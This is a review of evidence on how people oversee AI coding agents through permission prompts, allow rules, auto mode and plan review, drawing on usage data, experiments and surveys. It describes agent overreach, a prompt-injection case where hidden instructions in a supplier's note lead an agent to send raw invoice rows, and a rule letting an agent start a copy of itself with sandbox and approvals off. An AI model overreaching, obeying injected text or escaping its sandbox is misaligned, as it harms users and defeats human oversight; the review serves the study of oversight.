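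People may also care more about plans than about commands. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that in a typical session people make most of the decisions about what to do and Claude makes most of those about how to do it. A plan is mostly about what to do, while a shell command is mostly about how. Refusing a plan is also a normal step in improving it, whereas refusing a command delays work the user has already asked for.

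### Why the approval rate doesn't measure care

Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times and five of the actions are dangerous. One reviewer reads every prompt and refuses 30 actions, including all five dangerous ones. The other 25 are harmless, but the agent chose the wrong test or the reviewer thought of a better approach. Another reviewer reads none of the prompts but refuses 30 harmless actions when interrupting to type a new instruction.

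| | Perfect reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions refused, out of 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Harmless actions refused, out of 995 | 25 | 30 |
| Prompts approved, out of 1,000 | 970 | 970 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 0% |

The approval rate equals 1 − *dc* − (1 − *d*)*h*, where *d* is the share of prompts that are dangerous, *c* is the catch rate (the share of dangerous actions that the user refuses) and *h* is the share of harmless actions that the user refuses. If five prompts in a thousand are dangerous, raising the catch rate from zero to 100 per cent lowers the approval rate by only half a percentage point, while raising *h* from 1 to 4 per cent lowers it by almost three points. When dangerous prompts are this rare, the approval rate mostly reflects how often people refuse harmless actions.

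A high approval rate would show that users miss most dangerous actions if such actions were common. If a tenth of all prompts were dangerous, users who refuse 3 per cent of prompts could catch at most 30 per cent of the dangerous ones. But the true share is probably below 3 per cent, in which case the same users could catch them all. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the agent actions it sampled from its public programming interface (API) appeared irreversible. The share among permission prompts may be higher, since agents don't usually ask before harmless steps such as reading a file, but many irreversible actions are also what the user wanted.

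A high approval rate does not by itself show that a reviewer is inattentive. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's model reviewer approves around 99 per cent of the requests it sees, more than Claude Code's users do, yet it refused about 90 per cent of the artificial cases of overreach in OpenAI's tests. Approval rates also don't show how often people catch dangerous requests, so Anthropic had to measure this by planting a dangerous command in front of 1,053 paid testers.

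### Rules that cover nearly everything

Allow rules leave a clearer record than approvals because they stay in the settings files. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for shell commands, and that the share was growing by about a percentage point a week.

Some of these rules let the agent run almost any command without asking. Anthropic writes that 5 per cent of users allow any shell command, and another 43 per cent allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python or Node, which in practice gives the agent the same freedom, since a script can contain any command. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a hand-made rule. If they refer to all users, 48 in every 100 had effectively opened the whole shell to the agent; if they refer only to rule-makers,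 about 24 in 100 had. Even on the lower figure, roughly a quarter of users could no longer rely on "Manual" to show them the riskiest commands.

The security company UpGuard (2026) studied such rules in 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub, probably without much thought, since these files are meant to stay on the developer's own machine.

| What the rule allows without a prompt | Share of files |
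|---|---|
| Any `find` command | 29.0% |
| Any `rm` command | 22.2% |
| Any `git push` | 19.7% |
| Any Python command | 14.5% |
| Any Node command | 14.4% |
| Starting a shell with any command | 2.6% |

The `find` rule looks the most harmless. The command searches for files, but it also has an option that runs any other command on whatever it finds. A developer who has only seen the agent use it for searching has little reason to think of that option.

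UpGuard counted files, and one developer may have many of them. Someone with a Python rule in one project out of ten would add one file with the rule and nine without it, while Anthropic would count that person as one user with the rule. This difference and the earlier date of UpGuard's count may explain why its shares are lower. The sample could also overstate the shares if developers who publish their settings by accident are less careful than most. UpGuard sells security services, so it had a reason to stress the danger, but anyone can repeat its count.

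Only 1.1 per cent of the files contained a deny rule. Prohibitions take more effort to create than permissions, and this seems to strongly affect which rules people write. People may also want fewer interruptions and see no need for limits until something goes wrong.

UpGuard's explanation for the breadth of the rules is that Claude Code offers to save a rule when a user keeps approving similar actions, and the rule must be broad enough to match commands that differ slightly. Someone who has approved a dozen Python scripts may be offered a rule for every Python script. The breadth then comes from the product's suggestion as much as from the user's judgement, so a saved rule is weak evidence that the user thought about everything it covers.

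Ignorance can't fully explain such rules, because people who build these systems write them too. Trębacz and colleagues found that "a sizable minority" of users in OpenAI's internal traffic allowed every command beginning with `python`, though they don't give the number. In Codex, such a rule lets matching commands run outside the sandbox as well as without approval. The researchers also found a settings file that always allowed the agent to start a second copy of Codex with approvals and the sandbox switched off.

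### Sessions without prompts

In February 2026, before auto mode existed, Anthropic measured how often people let Claude Code run without any manual approval. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions did so in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

Users also interrupted Claude more often as they gained experience. Those with about ten sessions stopped it in the middle of 5 per cent of turns, and experienced users around 9 per cent. A turn is the work Claude does between the user's instruction and the moment it finishes or asks something. Both results cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

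In its August figures, Anthropic reports that 25 per cent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and that 62 per cent of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Neither figure measures the share of people who habitually work in bypass mode. If a tenth of users always did, and each ran three times as many sessions as each of the others, they would account for 25 per cent of sessions. The 62 per cent includes both people who switched off nearly every prompt and people who once saved a rule for running their tests.

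OpenAI has published less usage data. According to Trębacz and colleagues, most of the text that Codex's desktop app processed within the company in April 2026 came from sessions in which a model reviewer answered the approval requests. Measuring by volume of text gives most weight to long unattended runs, so this could be true even if most employees usually answered approval requests themselves.

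Testing Prediction 4, that people will settle on one level and seldom adjust it to the task, requires records of individual users switching modes, which neither company has reported. The API data offer some indirect support. Claude judged that a person was involved in 87 per cent of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones, whereas operators who matched supervision to difficulty would produce the opposite pattern. Anthropic's explanation is that step-by-step approval becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that experienced users may bring more of the complex tasks. Complex tasks are also not necessarily more dangerous, since a long refactoring job may be harmless and a one-line command may delete a database.

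### Why automatic approval rises with experience

Anthropic interprets the gradual rise from 20 to over 40 per cent as users steadily gaining trust. Data on its own staff's use give this some support. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. It is reasonable to give more freedom to an agent that fails less, and in Lee's account of process control, people hand work over to automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the work themselves.

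A gradual curve doesn't show that any one user's trust grew gradually, because the average would rise just as smoothly if each user switched abruptly from manual to automatic approval at a different time. A better test would be whether users tighten permissions after the agent does damage, as Lee's operators tended to take over after a fault. If they don't, it is hard to tell their trust from habit. Saving time could also produce the same curve without any change in trust. In Kirlik's calculations, leaving the autopilot on is worthwhile even when the pilot's opinion of it stays the same. Anthropic writes that many users set up blanket rules "for convenience".

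Outside data cast doubt on the idea that users increasingly trust the quality of the agent's work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had agreed to log in public, about 69 per cent of them from Claude Code. Only 59 per cent of agent-written code survived into users' commits. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46 per cent of prompts. These developers don't seem to take the agent's output on faith, but they may still trust it not to wreck their disk, which is the kind of trust that matters when someone turns off permission prompts.

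Fatigue would explain both the high approval rate and the switch to bypass mode. Of the 290 incident reports studied in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved automatic approval by users who didn't want to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Usage counts could test the fatigue explanation if they included how long people take to answer each prompt. If people came to approve long, unfamiliar commands as quickly as `npm test`, that would be much more direct evidence of fatigue than a 97 per cent approval rate. Fatigue doesn't easily explain why the switch continues over hundreds of sessions, since a heavy user will have met hundreds of prompts within days. Perhaps some people tolerate them for longer.

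The people at the far end of Anthropic's curve are unusually heavy users. Those who signed up after 19 September and had 750 sessions by the time of the February report must have averaged about five sessions a day, weekends included. The curve could rise without anyone changing their behaviour if people who approve automatically are more likely to keep using the tool. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and 80 never do. If 15 of the 20 and 20 of the 80 are still active after 750 sessions, the share of users who approve automatically rises from 20 to 43 per cent.

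Causation may also run the other way, because people who approve automatically can leave one session running and start another, so they reach 750 sessions sooner. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that the autonomy people said they gave agents varied much more between developers than between kinds of work, which suggests that lasting personal differences are large enough to matter here. Some of the rise almost certainly comes from which users stay. Anthropic has the records to measure how much, by following the same people from their first session to their 750th.

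### Approving less and watching more

Anthropic's preferred explanation, and the most reassuring, is that users change strategy as they gain experience. New users check each action before it happens and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, the rise in interruptions from 5 to 9 per cent of turns shows that people still supervise the agent after they stop approving each action.

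Anthropic published one curve for automatic approval and another for interruptions. Both rise with experience, but that doesn't show that the same people account for both increases. The users who interrupt most might be those who still approve everything by hand. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input whatever the mode. And new users start with prompts, so they can refuse an action at the prompt, while users without prompts have to interrupt to stop it. Interruptions would therefore rise somewhat as people stopped using prompts, even if they paid less attention than before.

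A rate per turn can also be misleading when turns contain different amounts of work. If a newcomer's turn has ten actions, interrupting 5 per cent of turns means one interruption for every 200 actions. If an experienced user's turn has thirty, interrupting 9 per cent of turns means one for every 333. Interruptions per action would have fallen even though interruptions per turn nearly doubled. The threefold difference in actions per turn is a guess. Across all users, Anthropic found that the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

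*AI Agent Autonomy*, a study by the vendor jellyfishresearch, used Claude Code records from client companies to estimate how much of each turn a person was actively involved in. Turns with little involvement made up 9 per cent of the shorter turns and 83 per cent of the longest. These figures are less alarming than they sound, because the study defines a turn as the agent's run between two human inputs, so a very long turn is almost bound to show little involvement. The records also don't show whether a user was interrupting the agent or adding information, and some of the longest runs were spent waiting for other software to finish.

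The reasons for interrupting matter more than the rate. For Anthropic's February report, Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32 per cent, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In smaller groups, people had got enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. The published categories cover only about two thirds of the interruptions and include none for stopping a dangerous action, although a few such cases may be counted under "excessive" or fall in the remainder. So people do seem to watch the agent, but mostly to steer the work, and they could still miss a harmful command that runs in half a second and looks like part of the job.

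Baumann and colleagues independently found that users interrupted between 3.5 and 5.2 per cent of turns in the Claude Code sessions they studied, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The rate stayed stable over the months of data and was close to Anthropic's figure for new users, but the comparison is loose. They tracked the rate by calendar date rather than by each user's experience, so a steady arrival of new users could hide a rise among experienced ones. Their volunteers were also early adopters who were willing to publish their sessions.

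Baumann and colleagues also used these data to compare sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99 per cent of the committed code with sessions in which person and agent wrote it together. Users pushed back about equally often in both, but an automated scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in the first kind and 0.15 in the second. The projects may differ in ways that affect the count, and Baumann and colleagues didn't sort sessions by permission mode, but equal amounts of correction after the fact evidently didn't produce equally safe code. This is what one would expect from the laboratory experiments on monitoring, in which people who watched automation while doing other work missed many of its failures.

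Among the explanations for the rise, the monitoring account has the best direct evidence that people stay involved, but the weakest evidence that their involvement prevents harm. The explanation based on which users stay is the hardest to doubt, because so few people run five sessions a day.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also tried to compare what goes wrong under manual approval and under auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data, and had a model grade each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One scale measured the severity of harm, where 0 meant a reversible action on the user's own files, 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. The other measured how explicitly the user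 had asked for the action, to separate requested harm from overreach.

Harmful actions of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of flagged auto-mode sessions. Anthropic reports that the gap held at every severity level it tested. This is the only published comparison of the two modes based on harm in ordinary work, so it is more informative than an approval rate, but several features of the method weaken it.

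Auto mode was still optional in May and June, so users chose their own mode. Those who switched it on may have been more experienced, or may have used it for safer projects and kept Manual for delicate ones. Anthropic advises using Manual for high-stakes changes to production systems. If people follow this advice, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm, and the comparison will make the reviewer look better than it is.

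The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it can't give the rate of harm among all sessions. Suppose Anthropic's systems flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because auto-mode sessions run longer and do more. At 6.3 and 2.4 per cent, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto-mode sessions would contain serious overreach, so auto mode would be more harmful per session. This would be true whenever the systems flagged auto-mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. They may flag auto-mode sessions equally often or less often, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the rates.

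A model graded the sessions, and its errors may favor auto mode. If it resembles the model that reviews actions in auto mode, it could miss the same harmful actions, and the count of harm under auto mode would be too low. Harmful actions that a person approved would not be undercounted in this way. Having people grade a random sample of the sessions, without knowing the mode, would show how much this matters.

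Some of the harm in "manual approval" sessions probably came from commands that ran without a prompt, because many users had rules covering all of Python or Node. Auto mode suspends such rules, so it could reduce harm even if its reviewer judged commands no better than a person would. The comparison is fair for Anthropic's purpose of measuring auto mode against what users actually do, but it is a poor guide for someone who reads every prompt and has saved no broad rules. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully.

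The comparison with Manual leaves out sessions in bypass mode. If auto mode draws people away from bypass mode, its benefit could be larger than the comparison suggests. Anthropic published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The flagged sessions are private, so nobody outside the company can repeat the grading.

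## Controlled experiments on permission prompts

Security researchers studied how people answer prompts well before coding agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises some of that work. In a 2010 field experiment on consent dialogs, Böhme and Köpsell found that people accept a dialog by rule of thumb when it resembles boilerplate they have seen before. Felt and colleagues reported in 2012 that few Android users paid attention to the permission screens shown when they installed an app, and that few understood them. In a large field study of browser warnings published in 2013, Akhawe and Felt showed that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design.

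Like the dialogs that people have learned to accept, coding agents' permission prompts look alike and explain little. Perplexity and Anthropic have both named approval fatigue as a core weakness of asking users to approve each action, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Experiments can test for this fatigue by showing people a dangerous request and counting how many refuse it.

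### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

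The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
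| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode was right in 800 of the 806 disagreements, so chance can't explain the gap. The table also suggests that the testers would have been a poor backup for auto mode. They refused 15 per cent of the commands it blocked but only 5 per cent of those it missed. If the testers' misses had been independent of auto mode's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, instead of 6. Those commands apparently looked harmless to people too. Together, auto mode and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone.

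Showing each tester a single dangerous prompt was realistic, because such requests are rare in ordinary work, and it meant that no earlier one had put the tester on guard. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If it used only ten or so, the 89 per cent mostly reflects which of those auto mode recognised, and its catch rate on other commands could be quite different. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode stopped in this study, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have caught 100 per cent of the dangerous ones.

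The testers had little reason to protect the files, which weren't theirs. A developer with a week of unsaved work in the folder has much more to lose and might read the prompts more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than a developer late in the working day. Anthropic doesn't describe how the testers were paid, and payment per finished task would have rewarded speed.

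Anthropic published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default, without including the commands or the data, so an independent replication would be valuable. Still, these objections would have to be very strong to account for the gap, because real developers would need to catch dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did to match auto mode on this set.

### Does attention fall with repetition?

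Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is direct evidence that people catch less as prompts accumulate, provided the early and late groups were otherwise alike. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when the command appeared. If the timing was random, the two groups should have been similar. If the command always came after, say, half an hour, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts were those who clicked fastest, and they might have refused less at any point.

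Repetition also explains only a small part of the testers' poor result. If all of them had kept the early refusal rate of 17 per cent, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143. Those 36 extra refusals are about 4 per cent of the 910 commands they approved. Most misses therefore came from people who hadn't yet answered many prompts in that session. They may have brought the habit of approving from earlier work or never learned to judge such commands. In either case, breaks within a session or fewer prompts would not help much.

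The fall from 17 to 5 per cent could also come from people learning that prompts are harmless, rather than from tiredness. Suppose a tester starts with no idea how common dangerous prompts are and uses a simple textbook rule, which puts the chance that the next prompt is dangerous at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* harmless ones. This estimate falls from 14 per cent after 5 harmless prompts to about 2 per cent after 50, so reading carefully becomes much less worthwhile even if the tester isn't tired.

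The explanations call for different remedies. A tired reviewer needs fewer prompts or a rest, while one who has learned to expect no harm needs evidence that harm is possible. In the 1993 experiments by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people caught more failures when the automation's reliability varied than when it stayed constant. This suggests that an agent could keep its user alert by occasionally showing a fake dangerous request and then saying it was a test. Anthropic's study used such a request once to measure attention, but didn't test whether repeating it would restore attention.

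### Approving each action or setting rules in advance

Standing rules can also reduce the number of prompts. Yan tested them on people without software backgrounds in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (August 2026). The analysis covers 113 US residents who supervised a simulated assistant through one day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes.

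The assistant took 18 actions. Eleven served the day's stated goals, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, including buying a $25 lounge pass, reading the participant's bank transactions and posting publicly about the trip.

One group allowed or denied every action. In another, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand, approving 8 and leaving 10, including all 7 cases of overreach, for the participant to decide. The rules group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Five routine actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

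| | Participant decides every action | Model review first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided every action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), after adjustment for differences between actions and their order. It blocked 14.5 points less than the model-review group, but this difference wasn't reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules didn't clearly save time either, though over a longer day they might have saved more time than they took to set. All three groups allowed most of the required actions.

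Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most rules left the decision to a later prompt. Participants approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions that the "ask" rules sent them as prompts. These approvals accounted for most of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, and the other 15 ran under "allow" rules.

But an "ask" rule leads to the same kind of prompt that the per-action group saw, so it doesn't explain why the rules group did worse. When a prompt for overreach appeared, the rules group approved it 67 per cent of the time and the per-action group 40 per cent. Part of the difference may arise because the strictest participants had chosen "never" and no longer received prompts. That can't be the whole explanation, because 60 per cent of all overreach actions went ahead in the rules group, counting those that rules blocked or allowed,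 against 40 per cent in the per-action group. Perhaps people who had asked to be consulted took the prompt as a sign that the system was following their wishes, and relaxed, but Yan notes that the design can't show the reason.

Participants often departed from their earlier views. Before the day began, they all said how they would want an assistant to handle eight examples. In 56 cases, a participant in the rules group had answered "never" to an example, then set "ask" for its category, and later received a prompt for the matching action. They approved 24 of these prompts. The disadvantage of "ask" was clearest for private information. Both actions in that category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking anything legitimate, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. They couldn't have known in advance that both actions would be overreach, and may have thought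 it prudent to keep the choice open.

Yan counted an action as overreach if the task did not require it, even if the participant wanted it. In the per-action group, 30 of 34 people allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm the flight, and many of them may have been glad it did. Nobody lost real money or privacy in the simulation. Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment ended. Without them, the group had only 16 members, but the gap from the per-action group was similar, at 25 points.

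In this experiment, the group with the most prompts blocked the most overreach, so fewer prompts did not improve decisions. Eighteen prompts may be too few for attention to fall much. Participants also judged their own protection poorly, since all three groups felt about equally in control.

### "Always allow" with a boundary

Yan suggests that products offer narrower rules, such as one for messages to a single recipient. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) built and tested something similar in *Options, Not Clicks*. Their program, ConLeash, sits between an agent and the outside tools it calls. For example, when the agent wants to search for a price list, the user can allow searches of that file or of everything in the sales folder. If the agent later tries to search the whole home folder, ConLeash prompts the user again, whereas an ordinary "always allow" for the search tool would let that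 search run without a prompt.

Sixteen people did three tasks with ConLeash and three with a conventional dialog offering "allow", "deny" and "always allow". Before the tasks, 13 said they used "always allow" to get rid of prompts, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully. They chose "always allow" in 13.3 per cent of their decisions with the conventional dialog, and a bounded version of it in 46.3 per cent with ConLeash. These bounded approvals let 41.9 per cent of the agent's calls run without a further prompt.

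People evidently will use narrow permissions when a prompt offers them. This supports UpGuard's suggestion that saved rules are broad partly because of what the product proposes. If so, a product could limit drift by changing the options in the dialog, without asking users to be more disciplined.

The safety benefit is less certain. ConLeash led people to save more permissions than the conventional dialog did, which is safer only if they reconsider when the agent reaches a boundary. The comparison recorded which options people chose and how they rated the two dialogs, but not how many dangerous requests they refused. Participants who said they seldom read prompts may not read the boundary prompt either. People may also save more permissions with the conventional dialog in practice than they did in the study, because three short tasks gave them little reason to save any.

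ConLeash also let participants state prohibitions in ordinary language, such as never sending a tax form to anyone else. It enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions they wrote, and the three failures came from vague wording such as "don't touch my photos". By contrast, hardly any of the settings files in UpGuard's sample contained a deny rule. The ConLeash study asked participants for prohibitions, so it doesn't show that people would write them unasked, but it suggests that deny rules are rare partly because they are hard to write.

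Fifteen of the sixteen participants preferred ConLeash. This preference is weaker evidence than the difference in what they chose, because the sample was small and recruited from departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn, and ConLeash's developers asked the questions.

### Showing what an action would complete

A user can read a prompt carefully and still approve something harmful, because the evidence of harm may lie several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved, the tool is permitted and the file name looks ordinary.

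The experiment compared four versions of the prompt with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per version. The simplest briefly described the action. Another added its exact details, such as the file and recipient. The log version also included the user's original instructions and all earlier steps in order. The consequence version contained the same facts as the log but combined the relevant ones into a statement, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It didn't say whether this broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were harmful.

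| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving volunteers the facts. It is uncertain whether connecting those facts for them helps further. The consequence version did 7.9 points better than the log version after adjustment, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Where a violation depended on several earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each version. They also approved somewhat fewer harmless requests as the prompts became more detailed, so some of the improvement may reflect a greater readiness to refuse.

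Fifty decisions would take about 14 minutes with short descriptions and 28 minutes with consequence statements, and the volunteers rated the fuller prompts as considerably more work. A product could probably use them only for a few important actions, and it would need a way to choose those actions.

A better display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies with a computer-use agent. A new display of the agent's steps helped people find errors faster and raised their confidence, but didn't meaningfully improve their final accuracy. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, confidence matched accuracy slightly better with the consequence version than with the log. But every consequence statement in that experiment was correct. Hossain and colleagues warn that people might believe a wrong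 one, and propose testing this next.

The experiments with planted harmful requests produced very different catch rates.

| Experiment and condition | Harmful requests | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | 1 per session | about 5% |
| Anthropic, early in the session | 1 per session | about 17% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan, deciding every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |
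| Hossain and colleagues, consequence statement | 6 of 12 | 76% |

The participants and the kinds of harm differed, so the table can't isolate a cause. One plausible cause is how common the harm was. Anthropic's testers were busy with coding work and met one bad request, while the other participants only had to judge requests, a third or more of which were bad. People in the older monitoring experiments also detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. Hossain and colleagues recommend varying how often harmful requests occur. Until someone does, the 76 per cent is best read as what people can achieve when they expect harmful requests. A developer in the middle of other work will probably do worse.

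### Confirmation inside a task

An agent can ask for confirmation at every step or only at the end, or it can leave the user to watch and step in. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested the last approach. Each participant did eight web tasks alone and eight while overseeing OpenAI's Operator, on pages that included manipulative designs. Letting the recording of the agent's actions continue counted as approval. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, overseeing the agent helped people avoid the manipulation, but it narrowed their attention and added mental load.

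Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, looked for a schedule between checking every step and checking only at the end. In a preliminary study, seven of eight participants disliked confirming only at the end, and one said checking every step would be worse than doing the task themselves. Participants commonly checked the result and, if they noticed a problem, searched the steps from the beginning for the first mistake, corrected it, and had the agent redo everything after it.

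Their model uses this pattern to place the checks. It calculates the schedule with the lowest expected total time from the chance that each step is right and the time needed to confirm, to find a mistake and to redo a step. One of their test tasks has eight shopping steps of 20 seconds each. The agent has an 87.5 per cent chance of getting each step right, so it would complete all eight correctly only 34 per cent of the time. If it goes wrong at step 2 and the only check is at the end, it runs all eight steps and then redoes seven, which takes 300 seconds. With an extra check after step 4, it redoes only three steps, and the total is 220 seconds plus the time for that check. The extra check saves no time if the mistake comes at step 8.

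The researchers tested the model's schedules on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Intermediate checks cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5 per cent, compared with a single check at the end. They saved the most time, about 29 per cent, when the mistake came early, and slowed the task slightly when it came late. Each check also took 38 per cent less time, since people had fewer steps to look over. Thirty-nine of the 48 preferred the intermediate checks.

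This result supports stopping a few times at well-chosen points, but mainly to save work. Zhou and colleagues did not compare their schedule with approval of every step, and six of each participant's seven trials contained a mistake, so participants had good reason to look for one. The model also assumes that redoing a step repairs it, which isn't true of a deleted file or an email sent to the wrong person. The researchers suggest adding compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's accuracy.

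Participants also misjudged where checks were needed. Many saw the shopping task as trivial and expected few checks in it, although the agent's error rate per step was higher there than in the other two tasks. Zhou and colleagues' participants could judge how important a task was, which is the usual argument for letting operators choose, but not how likely the agent was to get it wrong. A product might estimate that likelihood better from records of many sessions.

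### Plans, actions and results

In Claude Code's records, users reject plans far more often than single actions, and there are reasons to expect them to judge plans better. A plan arrives once, before work starts, so it doesn't interrupt the user or follow a series of prompts that the user has grown used to. It is usually in ordinary language and shows how the steps fit together. But the agent writes its exact commands later. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of one action. For example, "Clear the old test data" may be a sensible step in a plan, but the agent may carry it out in the wrong folder.

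*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is the closest experiment to a test of permission prompts. In it, 248 people used an assistant built on GPT-3.5, an older model, for six simulated everyday tasks such as paying a credit card bill and planning a trip. Some participants could edit the assistant's plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both and some could do neither.

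In two of the tasks, editing the plan and reviewing actions helped correct different mistakes. In a currency exchange, the plan combined two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one. No participant who couldn't edit the plan got the right outcome, even if they reviewed every action, because no prompt appeared for the missing transaction. Between 10 and 13 per cent of those who could edit the plan succeeded. In the trip-planning task, the plan was correct, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Reviewing actions raised the success rate from 6 to 23 per cent among people who couldn't edit the plan, and from 3 to 22 per cent among those who could.

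Plan review did not generally improve results. Averaged over all six tasks, the four groups' success rates ranged from 47 to 56 per cent and did not differ significantly. Three tasks came with flawed plans, and 79 to 97 per cent of participants who couldn't edit them trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Editing also damaged correct plans. In an alarm-setting task, for example, at least 89 per cent of participants who couldn't edit the correct plan got the right result, against 75 to 82 per cent of those who could. Involvement in either stage also took more mental effort.

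He and colleagues measured mistakes and trust, but none of their tasks involved a dangerous command. A direct test would randomly assign users to see the same harmful step in either a plan or a permission prompt, and compare how many refuse it. None of the experiments described here does this. Users would probably refuse the step more often in a plan when the plan shows the harm, as with "reset the database", and more often in a prompt when the harm depends on a folder name that the agent fills in later.

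People who approve a plan and let the agent run can still inspect the result. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw an agent whose work contained a hidden defect. They ran tests and looked at outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. They believed they had checked enough. Inspection can also come too late, for example after the agent has deleted the only copy of a file.

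## Interviews, surveys and incident reports

Usage records show that people accept almost every permission prompt, and experiments show that they miss most planted dangers, but neither reveals much about why. Two surveys from the summer of 2026 asked developers for their reasons, and public reports of damage show some of the ways oversight failed.

### How practitioners say they answer prompts

For *Let the Agent Do It*, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and built a survey from their answers. Of the 115 people who gave usable responses, eight hadn't noticed agents asking for permission, so 107 answered the questions about prompts. Respondents could choose several answers, so the shares below overlap.

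| What respondents said | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| They read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim them | 33.6% |
| They check which file the request names | 31.8% |
| They look at the command or title | 25.2% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time | 22.4% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

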